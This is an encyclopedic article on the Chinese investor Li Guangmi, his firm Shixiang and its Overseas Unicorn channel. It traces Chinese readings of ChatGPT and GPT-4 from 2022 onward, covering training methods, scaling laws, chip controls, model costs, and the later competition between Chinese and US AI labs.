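# Li Guangmi and Overseas Unicorn on ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023

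## Li Guangmi, Overseas Unicorn and the arrival of ChatGPT in China

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor and the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), an investment and research firm in Beijing. Its research channel, Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), publishes long Chinese-language analyses of foreign technology companies. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT are large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In the months that followed, Li and Overseas Unicorn were among those trying to explain to Chinese founders and investors why OpenAI had succeeded and what to expect next.

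### Li and Shixiang

Most public information about Li's career is second-hand and comes from investor databases. According to F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, Li joined the technology, media and telecoms team of Sequoia China (now HongShan) after graduating in 2015, and founded Shixiang in late 2019.

Shixiang buys into private companies that are already large, either in a funding round or from existing shareholders, and does not seem to back young startups directly. Its money comes from Chinese entrepreneurs and internet companies that want to own foreign technology. A second database, Altss' *Shixiang*, classifies the firm as a multi-family office, a business that manages the wealth of several families, which fits its client list fairly well. F4 Fund puts its assets under management at $1.5 billion and credits it with investments in more than twenty private companies, naming ByteDance, SpaceX,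 Epic Games and DeepSeek.

Two of those four, ByteDance and DeepSeek, matter for judging what Li says about AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds its own language models. DeepSeek is one of China's leading model developers. Shixiang invested in it only in mid-2026, putting in about 1.5 billion yuan (roughly $210 million), according to F4 Fund. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported in November 2026 that a Shixiang vehicle had joined the next round. That round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The DeepSeek investments came too late to have influenced what Li thought in 2023, but they give him a stake in how people now tell the story of Chinese AI.

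It is unclear whether Shixiang owned part of OpenAI or its rival Anthropic while the channel was writing about them. F4 Fund lists neither company and treats Li's public remarks about Anthropic as commentary, not as evidence of a holding, but it leaves most of the twenty-odd companies unnamed.

In June 2024 Shixiang launched AGIX, an index of about fifty listed companies picked from more than a thousand, and presented it as a Nasdaq 100 for the age of AI. The name plays on AGI, artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. Shixiang gave the index's ticker as SOLEAGIX, which the German index company Solactive assigns to its Solactive Etna Artificial General Intelligence Index. Solactive (2024) announced in July that an American exchange-traded fund from the manager KraneShares would track that index. The fund later bought Anthropic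 shares, which made up 4.45% of its net assets according to Wenner (2025), in *KraneShares AI ETF AGIX Buys Anthropic Shares*. Wenner names Etna Capital Management as the fund's partner, though, and does not mention Shixiang. KraneShares has since renamed the index Solactive Worldline. The ticker ties Shixiang to the index, but it does not show that Shixiang owned any Anthropic stock.

The interest that does date back to 2022 is simpler. A firm that helps wealthy Chinese clients buy foreign technology companies has a commercial reason to publish research that makes such companies look important. This is a reason to look harder at the optimistic parts, but not to dismiss the research, much of which anyone can check against later events.

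### The channel and its readers

Penny, a co-founder of Shixiang, started Overseas Unicorn, so the channel's opinions are not necessarily Li's. Its podcast page describes nearly 200 studies over "the past three years", covering more than 150 companies, but the description is undated. If the channel wrote it for the podcast's launch in March 2023, the studies began in about 2020, soon after the firm was founded. A later description would mean the studies began later too.

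The channel publishes its studies free on the messaging platform WeChat and gives no readership figures, so the guest list of one event is a better guide to its audience. On 19 March 2023, five days after the release of GPT-4, Overseas Unicorn held a three-hour closed meeting about the model. Li attended, as did Li Zhifei, who runs the Chinese AI company Mobvoi (出门问问), and Fu Yao of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. Dai Yusen of the venture firm ZhenFund and investors from Source Code Capital and 5Y Capital were also there. An edited recording became the podcast's first episode on 30 March. The channel had enough standing among people who built or funded AI products to gather them within a week. Li has kept that standing. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* is a transcript of a later panel on which he questioned leading Chinese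 model developers, including Tang Jie of Zhipu and Yao Shunyu of Tencent.

The reading list attached to the March 2023 episode gives some sign that the channel was following OpenAI early, but no firm proof that it had picked out the company before the public did. The list includes undated studies of Anthropic and of OpenAI and "AIGC" (AI-generated content, a fashionable term in Chinese investment circles in 2022), an interview-style piece on an OpenAI founder's predictions, and an essay on ChatGPT. The last two are also undated. The ChatGPT essay must be later than November 2022. The Anthropic study almost certainly is too, since its title refers to Google siding with the company, and news of Google's investment broke in February 2023. Only the OpenAI study and the piece on the founder's predictions could plausibly predate ChatGPT.

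### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

OpenAI never published a paper on ChatGPT. It wrote in its announcement that it had used the same methods as for an earlier model, InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had described those methods in March 2022 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, which remains the best public guide to how ChatGPT was trained.

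Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it is still a poor assistant. Someone who typed a question into GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, might get back several more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

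OpenAI then hired about forty contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained the model further on roughly 13,000 of these examples. This is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts text, but the text is now a helpful reply. For ChatGPT the contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is quicker. That is the practical idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. It goes in three steps:

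1. The model writes between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that reproduces the rankings. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.
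3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. Without that penalty it tends to drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and this result drew attention. When the models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

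The small model was better than the large one at doing what people asked, but it did not contain more knowledge. The evidence was also limited, because the judges were a small group who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's own customers. Still, the finding clearly mattered commercially. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. A company could therefore make something the public would want to use with comparatively little additional computing, but only if it already had a strong pretrained model.

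### Scaling laws

OpenAI had been willing to pay for the expensive stage partly because of a scaling law, a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls as computation, data and model size grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published the best-known version in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured error as "loss", which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the token that comes next. When they used computation most efficiently, loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05.

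That exponent is small in the sense that ten times the computation lowers the loss by only 11%, multiplying it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to about 2.67, then to 2.38 with another factor of ten, and to 2.12 with a third. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less.

The law was attractive because it was regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models, extend the trend line and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. The estimate did not extend to the point at which a model would write working code or pass a law exam, so betting on scale in 2020 was still risky.

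Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra computation into a bigger model and relatively little into more text, but in March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained on about 300 billion. Parameter count was therefore already a poor way to compare models when ChatGPT appeared, though it was popular at the time for comparing Chinese and American ones.

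### China in the winter of 2022–23

The law tying a model's quality to computation was unwelcome in China because the US government had restricted exports of advanced chips to the country on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating power and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. These included Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard processors for training large models. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese buyers, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The lower speed slows training, because thousands of chips must keep sharing their results, but does not prevent it. A year later the US government restricted the A800 too. By Kaplan's figures, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computation and the same methods would end up with a loss about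 12% higher. Better methods could make up part of that difference, which is one reason the controls did not determine in advance whether Chinese developers could compete.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong. Some people there reached it through virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, or bought accounts from resellers. Many others knew it from screenshots and articles, so channels that could explain it in Chinese probably benefited.

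The claim that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months spread especially widely. The figure came from analysts at the bank UBS, not from OpenAI. They estimated it for January 2023 using data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, and Reuters reported their note at the start of February. Such an estimate is less reliable than a count of accounts because it can count one person on two devices twice, and it can't separate regular users from people who were just curious. ChatGPT's growth was clearly extraordinary, but investors who relied on the figure in early 2023 were relying on an estimate from web traffic. In November 2023, OpenAI announced its own figure of 100 million weekly users.

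Chinese observers disagreed about whether ChatGPT was a leap or a well-packaged set of known techniques. The publication record supported the second view. Google researchers had introduced the transformer, the network design underlying GPT-3, in 2017; the main ideas of RLHF dated from the same year; and the InstructGPT paper had been public for almost nine months. But the papers did not provide the training data, the contractors' rankings or the experience of keeping a very large training run going. Observers who agreed on every technical fact could still disagree about how long a Chinese company would need to catch up, which was what investors cared about.

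Some attributed ChatGPT's success to the people who built it. AMiner's *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023), published in February 2023 by the Chinese academic database, counted 87 team members with an average age of 32. Ten had come from Google, and three had taken their first degrees at Tsinghua University in Beijing. AMiner concluded that young people whom others regard as short of research experience can make major breakthroughs. This was encouraging for Chinese laboratories, but the evidence is thin. The report did not compare the team with less successful ones, so it cannot show that youth or a famous university made the difference. Zhu and Liu (2024), in *大型语言模型行业图谱*, a Tsinghua survey of the large-language-model industry, gave a broader list of causes that included OpenAI's change of strategy, its technical advances, very large sums of money and strong computing power.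 This explanation is more convincing, if only because even a talented team could not have pretrained the model without money and computing power.

Money and chips also determined who in China could try to build a model like ChatGPT. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), published by the Chinese business outlet Waves (暗涌), reported that by May 2023 many startups were changing direction or retreating as the big technology companies moved in. High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund the article profiled, was an exception. It had just named its new model-building organisation DeepSeek, and it wanted to reproduce ChatGPT and then study general intelligence.

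## What the reports of late 2022 and 2023 said

It is unclear how Li himself explained OpenAI's success in 2023. He was one of many people at the closed meeting of 19 March, so an opinion in the recording is not necessarily his. The reading list attached to the recording gives the titles of the channel's studies but not their arguments.

Two texts from 2024 give some idea of how the channel and the firm worked. On 21 February, Overseas Unicorn published an interview with Yang Zhilin, founder of the Beijing startup Moonshot AI and a former researcher at Google Brain and Meta AI. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang describes Moonshot as a mixture of OpenAI's technological idealism and ByteDance's approach to business. He cared most about models that could take in very long inputs without losing detail. Moonshot's assistant Kimi, released in October 2023, accepted 200,000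 characters at once. Yang, who was selling this product, expected a user's history with such a model to eventually make fine-tuning unnecessary. The interviewers wrote that they remembered this point best.

The other text is the Shixiang team's analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Huxiu reprinted. The team attributed the differences between the two companies partly to their founders' styles, their researchers' technical taste and their commercial plans. It wrote the analysis with at least a year more evidence than anyone had in early 2023. The fuller record of the earlier period comes from other scholars, founders and reporters in China, but their views are not evidence of Li's.

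### Why OpenAI and not Google

Comparing OpenAI with Google helps test explanations of why OpenAI released ChatGPT first. An advantage that both companies had can't explain OpenAI's lead.

AMiner's explanation, that OpenAI had talented people, does badly on this test. According to AMiner, nearly nine in ten of the 87 team members did technical work, most held degrees from famous universities, and about a quarter had worked on Codex, OpenAI's earlier model for writing code. The Codex figure is the most informative because it suggests that many of them had already helped turn a language model into a product. AMiner also singled out Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, who had worked on four of the seven projects it linked to ChatGPT. It advised young Chinese researchers to look to startups because it thought the big technology companies were becoming less innovative. But ten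 of the 87 had come from Google, and one had worked at the Chinese search company Baidu. Google could obviously hire such people, so the profile suggests at most that OpenAI used them differently.

The evidence for money and computing power is stronger. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors the following year. Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had projected spending about $416 million on computing and data in 2022, more than four times the $89 million for staff. This supports Zhu and Liu, who had pointed to money and computing power. They also mentioned a change of strategy. If they meant OpenAI's move in 2019 from a pure nonprofit to a structure that could take investors' money, that is hard to separate from the funding. But Google had more money than OpenAI, designed its own AI chips, and in April 2022 had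 published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Money and computing power therefore explain why so few companies could compete with OpenAI, but not why Google was late.

Technique doesn't separate the two any better. Zhu and Liu credited human feedback with taking ChatGPT beyond what a larger parameter count could achieve alone. Zhang Cheng of Fudan University in Shanghai, who had seen the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, told *Wen Hui Bao* (文汇报, 2023) in February that ChatGPT was not original technology. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the Chinese AI company Megvii, had used ChatGPT every day since its release and found its reasoning and its grasp of a long conversation well beyond what he had expected. Both could be right, since a familiar method can give surprising results on a strong enough model. But Google's sister company DeepMind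 had the method too. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, but did not release it to the public.

Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, cited a press report that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged and that its success came as a surprise. The report's figure of more than 30 million users after two months came from people with knowledge of the numbers, and Willison trusted it more than the famous estimate of 100 million. Zhao Juecheng (赵觉珵) and Liu Caiyu (刘彩玉) (2023), in *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪* ("ChatGPT fires the first shot of the large-model craze"), a year-end review for the *Global Times*, noted that OpenAI held no launch event and did no advance publicity.

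Google had more to lose than OpenAI. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff that wrong answers would hurt the company's reputation more than a startup's. Google also had a search advertising business to protect, which OpenAI did not. Most of Google's income came from advertising, much of it shown beside search results that a chatbot might replace.

The willingness to release an imperfect product is the cause that best distinguishes OpenAI from Google. The result was also partly luck, because OpenAI had planned and paid for large-scale pretraining over several years but had not planned the public's reaction. A Chinese founder could copy the release fairly cheaply, but not the underlying model.

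### What it cost to build a model

Chinese companies began announcing plans almost at once. *Wen Hui Bao* reported in February 2023 that Baidu would build its chatbot, Ernie Bot (文心一言), into its search service. The education company NetEase Youdao was working on spoken-language teaching and essay marking, and the speech-technology company iFlytek promised ChatGPT-like technology in its learning devices by May. Also in February, Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, publicly offered $50 million of his own money and looked for engineers to join him.

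Wang's $50 million was a large sum for an individual but not for training a large model. In her profile of High-Flyer in May, Yu wrote that a company was usually estimated to need 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips to train its own. She cited a report that no more than five companies in China, including High-Flyer, had over 10,000 graphics processors. At roughly $10,000 a chip, 10,000 A100s would have cost about $100 million, twice Wang's sum, before networking, electricity or salaries. Consistent with this estimate, 01.me (2023), the blog of the engineer Li Bojie, put the initial investment for a foundation model at hundreds of millions of dollars that August.

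Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known case for paying. Lee had run Google's business in China before founding the venture firm Sinovation, and in 2023 he started a company called Lingyi Wanwu, or 01.AI. The company would take "the most difficult path" and develop a language model from scratch, according to the South China Morning Post's *Venture capitalist Lee Kai-fu launches AI start-up*. Lee called the moment a historic opportunity. The commercial argument was that the Chinese market would probably stay closed to ChatGPT, so someone in China had to supply the models. That was a good argument for a Chinese model but a weaker one for Lee's, because a closed market offered no protection from domestic competitors, and China already had at least 79 language models with more than a billion parameters by May.

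Investors still backed Lee, and 01.AI passed a valuation of $1 billion in less than eight months, the South China Morning Post reported in November, after a funding round that included Alibaba's cloud business. It also released Yi-34B, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone could download and run. The company had borrowed from Sinovation to buy chips before American controls tightened again. Lee told The Edge Singapore, in essence, that the company had bet the farm and overspent its original bank account. Liao (2023), in *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*, relayed a Chinese report that the company had owed tens of millions of dollars before the round, partly because of model training.

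A rough calculation shows where such money did not go. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Yi-34B had 34 billion parameters and 01.AI trained it on about 3 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (34 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations

A thousand A100s running at a little under half their maximum speed would finish the run in about seven weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost two or three million dollars. A model company's other costs are chips bought in advance, failed experiments, data and staff.

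"From scratch" also needs some qualification. In November 2023, developers noticed that Yi's network design was almost identical to that of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, with a couple of components renamed. 01.AI acknowledged this and said it would restore the original names. The company had trained its own parameters, which was the expensive part, but it had not invented a new kind of model.

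Liang Wenfeng, the founder of High-Flyer and DeepSeek, similarly distinguished copying from research. He told Yu that a company could reproduce existing work fairly cheaply from published papers and code, with only a few training runs, but that research cost more because it required many experiments and better people. He wanted DeepSeek to do research. Lee and Liang probably talked differently in part because Lee had to show investors a competitive model quickly, while Liang could draw on a profitable hedge fund.

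### Models or applications

By the end of 2023, almost everyone agreed that China had too many models, but counts varied. Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) counted more than 100 for *Wen Hui Bao* in late November and called the tally incomplete. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had put the number at 238 earlier that month. Some counts included small models or fine-tuned versions of other people's models, so they are a poor guide to how many companies could pretrain a strong model. Shen also named Meituan's founder Wang Xing among the technology veterans entering the field, but he had only invested in a startup that Wang Huiwen had founded. Meituan bought the startup in June, after Wang Huiwen fell ill.

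Shen found that "busy" was the word people working on large models used most often. Liu, Suhoi and Zhao (2024) asked more than 30 Chinese AI practitioners to look back on the year, and the practitioners described companies that would only really stop for the Spring Festival.

Robin Li argued that repeatedly building basic models wasted resources and that China needed many more applications. Baidu would gain if other companies built their products on its model, so his advice was not neutral, but it was a reasonable response to the cost of entry. From July 2023, Meta also let most companies use its Llama 2 model commercially for free, so a founder could fine-tune that instead of pretraining a model.

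Several of 01.me's ten questions for founders were about choosing applications. Founders had to decide whether to sell to businesses or consumers, in China or abroad, and whether to raise yuan or dollars. The currency mattered because in August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in some Chinese AI companies. Another question was what "moat" would stop a competitor from copying the product, and a startup that relied on somebody else's model had no obvious answer.

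Demand was also uncertain. Lin Zhijia (林志佳, 2023), writing for the technology outlet TMTPost in June, stressed that finding commercial uses was important and cited a GoDaddy survey of 1,003 small American businesses. It found that 38% had tried generative AI in the previous few months, and three-quarters were very satisfied with it. The survey is decent evidence of curiosity among small American businesses, but it doesn't show much about whether Chinese companies would pay for generative AI.

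After GPT-4 came out, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Li Hang, who headed research at ByteDance, disagreed in an exchange that ChinaTalk translated. Li Hang expected China to do well in applications, as it had with the mobile internet, and thought that a large model would not always displace a small one built for a particular industry. Zhang replied that this time might be different because developers were now aiming at general intelligence. He said that some companies went bankrupt whenever OpenAI added a feature.

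They disagree about what happens to a specialised product when the general model improves. Better phones made delivery apps more useful during the mobile boom, but a better language model may take over the task that a startup sells. Li Hang's position is strongest for companies with private data, a physical service or customers who are difficult to win, and Zhang's is strongest for products that are little more than a prompt and a website. Neither could determine in general how many businesses belonged to each group.

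Liang avoided the problem by postponing applications. He said DeepSeek would concentrate on the model and not design products around it too early. He also wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology.

### GPT-4 and the expected gap

GPT-4 made OpenAI's lead over Chinese companies look larger. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Chinese companies that set out in February 2023 to match ChatGPT were therefore chasing a model that OpenAI had already surpassed internally. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computation, so Chinese developers could not follow a published method as they had with InstructGPT.

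OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. More importantly for China, GPT-4 answered about 80% of the questions correctly on a 57-subject test translated into Mandarin, while GPT-3.5 answered about 70% correctly in the original English. Chinese developers therefore could not rely on the language to protect their models from competition, only on OpenAI's absence from the market.

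Chinese forecasts were often confident. On 6 May 2023, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, promised that the company's Spark model would overtake ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English by 24 October. The target was ambiguous, because ChatGPT's free users had GPT-3.5 and its paying subscribers had GPT-4. Liang made a more modest prediction the same month, about having models rather than matching the best one. He expected both large Chinese companies and startups to have their own language models by 2024 at the latest, because OpenAI had shown the way and so much code and research was public.

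Zhu and Liu made the strongest claim, writing in January 2024 that China had reached a leading position by 2023 with technology it had developed itself. This is hard to accept if "leading" means ahead of the United States, but easier to defend if it refers to the number of models released. Zhao and Liu Caiyu cited a Beijing government white paper's finding that the United States and China together had released 80% of the world's general-purpose large models.

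The research group Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, roughly 35 times the figure for Yi-34B. Under Kaplan's scaling law, a developer using the same methods with 1/35 of the computation would get a loss about 19% higher. Yi was a smaller model that ordinary developers could run, so the comparison doesn't show the best China could do, but Lee was presenting Yi as proof that a Chinese startup could compete.

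### Safety and alignment

Safety came up little in this discussion, mostly as a matter of reliability or law. Two of 01.me's ten questions touch on it, one about whether developers could stop models from talking nonsense and the other about who would be legally responsible for the models. Neither is about whether people could keep control of much more capable systems, although another question for founders is whether their goal is AGI. Shen did report that worries about AI replacing people had become more urgent over the year.

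Founders had practical reasons to think about the law first. From 15 August 2023, the Chinese government required companies to keep the output of public generative AI services consistent with "core socialist values", and to pass a security assessment if a service could influence public opinion. A company that failed could not launch, while nothing comparable forced companies to investigate whether a future model might deceive its developers.

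It is also unclear what Li or Overseas Unicorn thought about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The channel had studied Anthropic by March 2023 and would have come across the subject, since the company's founders had left OpenAI largely over how to develop AI safely. Zhu and Liu described human feedback as a way to make a model better at following instructions, though OpenAI's researchers had also developed it as an alignment method.

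## How the readings held up from 2024 to 2026

Li's own opinions are easier to trace from 2024 on, mainly because of the *Global Large-Model Quarterly* (全球大模型季报), his recurring conversation with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) on her podcast. Interviews on the show run from two to seven hours, according to its Pod Engine directory entry, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. Machine-made summaries of them circulate online and are probably good enough for the gist of what Li said, but not for his exact words.

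### Scale and reinforcement learning

In September 2024, according to a summary, Li told Zhang that pretraining might be reaching a limit and that reinforcement learning would take over. The Shixiang team took a similar view that year in its comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Huxiu reprinted. It wrote that both companies had chosen "self-play" reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising against itself, for their next models.

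OpenAI released o1 on 12 September. It was the first prominent "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The press had reported on the project, code-named Strawberry, since July, so Li was well informed, but others knew about it too.

OpenAI kept the training method to itself. DeepSeek published one in January 2025 with its own reasoning model, R1. Its core has three steps:

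1. A pretrained model writes a group of answers to a problem that a program can check, such as a maths question or a coding exercise.
2. The program rewards each answer, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that end up above zero become more likely, and those below zero less likely.

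If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time.

Here a checking program does the job that contractors' preferences do in RLHF. This isn't really self-play, because the model has no opponent, but it worked, and Li was soon proved right about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experimental version, R1-Zero, went from about 16% to 71% on a 2024 American maths competition without fine-tuning on any human-written examples of reasoning. In *2025*, a review of the year, Willison (2025) called reasoning a signature feature of models from nearly every major laboratory.

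His doubt about pretraining has held up less well. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its pretrained models had predicted the company's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If pretraining had been near a limit, the loss should have fallen more slowly. The evidence covers only one company and one kind of text, but it is the most direct measurement available.

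Bigger training runs explain little of Anthropic's recent progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026) that most of it came from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By the 2020 law, five times the computation lowers the loss by only about 8%. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, which uses a great deal of it on experiments.

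Li made a similar argument in January 2026, when he said that computing power at every leading model company was growing about tenfold a year and that more experiments made a breakthrough more likely. The tenfold figure looks high. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, which is roughly fivefold a year. One company can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share, but the leading companies can't all do so for long.

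### OpenAI's lead

The lead that GPT-4 gave OpenAI lasted about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught up in March 2024, and 18 organisations had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 by December on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) lists them, and five are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Zhipu and 01.AI. OpenAI had regained the lead with o1 by then, and held it until DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after o1.

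By late 2026 OpenAI shared first place with Anthropic. Second Thoughts treats the race between the two as the most pivotal in the industry. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the world's most valuable startup. The Associated Press reported that investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, although Fable scored 17 points higher on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

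In 2024 the Shixiang team noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic were diverging. OpenAI was concentrating on cheaper models and on handling images and sound, and Anthropic on reasoning, especially for writing code. This was a good observation, since code later became one of Anthropic's main strengths. The team was less reliable on particular products. It called the coming "GPT-Next" and Claude 3.5 Opus the most critical events in the second half of the AGI story, but Anthropic never released a Claude 3.5 Opus.

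The team also estimated that the cost of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, could fall another tenfold. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, performed about as well on many tests and cost roughly a ninth as much to use. That supports the estimate for models of GPT-4o's quality, though OpenAI's own costs are not public.

By April 2026 Li regarded coding as the second act of AGI, according to a summary of that month's *Quarterly*. There are two good reasons to think coding is special. A program can check code, which suits the training method behind R1, and companies will pay extra for a model that makes fewer mistakes. In the panel discussion that Geopolitechs transcribed, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, illustrated the second reason with an engineer who has ten tasks a day. He said a top model might get nine right and a weaker one five, and that finding and fixing the weaker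 model's five mistakes takes time and money. Neither reason shows that skill at coding will carry over to work that a program can't check.

Zeng Ming (曾鸣), formerly Alibaba's chief strategist, argued on Zhang's podcast in September 2026 that neither of the current leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, was likely to be the big winner of the AI-native era. In January, Yao had named OpenAI, his former employer, as the most likely source of the next new method, though he thought commercial work had made it less inclined to experiment.

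### The gap between China and the United States

R1 was the strongest evidence yet that Chinese developers could follow quickly. DeepSeek built it on V3, whose network has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

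That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and V3 was the better model. Methods had improved enough in less than two years to more than make up the difference. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's training at $5.6 million, which many people mistook for the cost of the whole project.

A year after R1, some people building Chinese models were less confident than their admirers. Li moderated their panel at AGI-Next, a summit Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, and asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in three to five years. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic. He thought the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American companies could use much of theirs for new research,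 while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers.

Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might even be widening, because American companies kept most of their models closed and Chinese successes with open models made people feel better than they should. He had no measurements of the closed models, but Zhipu had just listed its shares, which gave him a reason to sound more optimistic.

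Yao was the optimist. He said Chinese teams could reproduce almost anything within months once someone had shown that it worked, and often improved on it, as they had with electric cars. His conditions for China to lead were harder to meet: its own advanced chipmaking machines, business customers more willing to pay, and more researchers prepared to work on problems that might have no solution. Li gave no probability of his own, and closed by asking for more computing power for young researchers and three to five years of patience.

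The models released since then fit a gap of months better than one of years. In *ai-in-china*, Willison (2026) judged in April that DeepSeek's V4 was almost on the frontier at a fraction of the price. In *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*, Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released that autumn, was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks. It cost half as much as Opus 5.5. However, Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and Opus 5.5 was not Anthropic's strongest model.

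Chinese companies lead more clearly in open-weight models, which Axios described in July as dominated by China. They also do more than copy. In November Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.4, whose network runs the same group of layers several times, making it deeper without adding parameters. Willison (2026) noted in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* that the American company Thinking Machines Lab had described a similar design within the same week. One unusual design is only weak evidence against Yao's complaint about risk-taking.

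People disagree about how much of this progress depends on distilling American models, which means training weaker models on their outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

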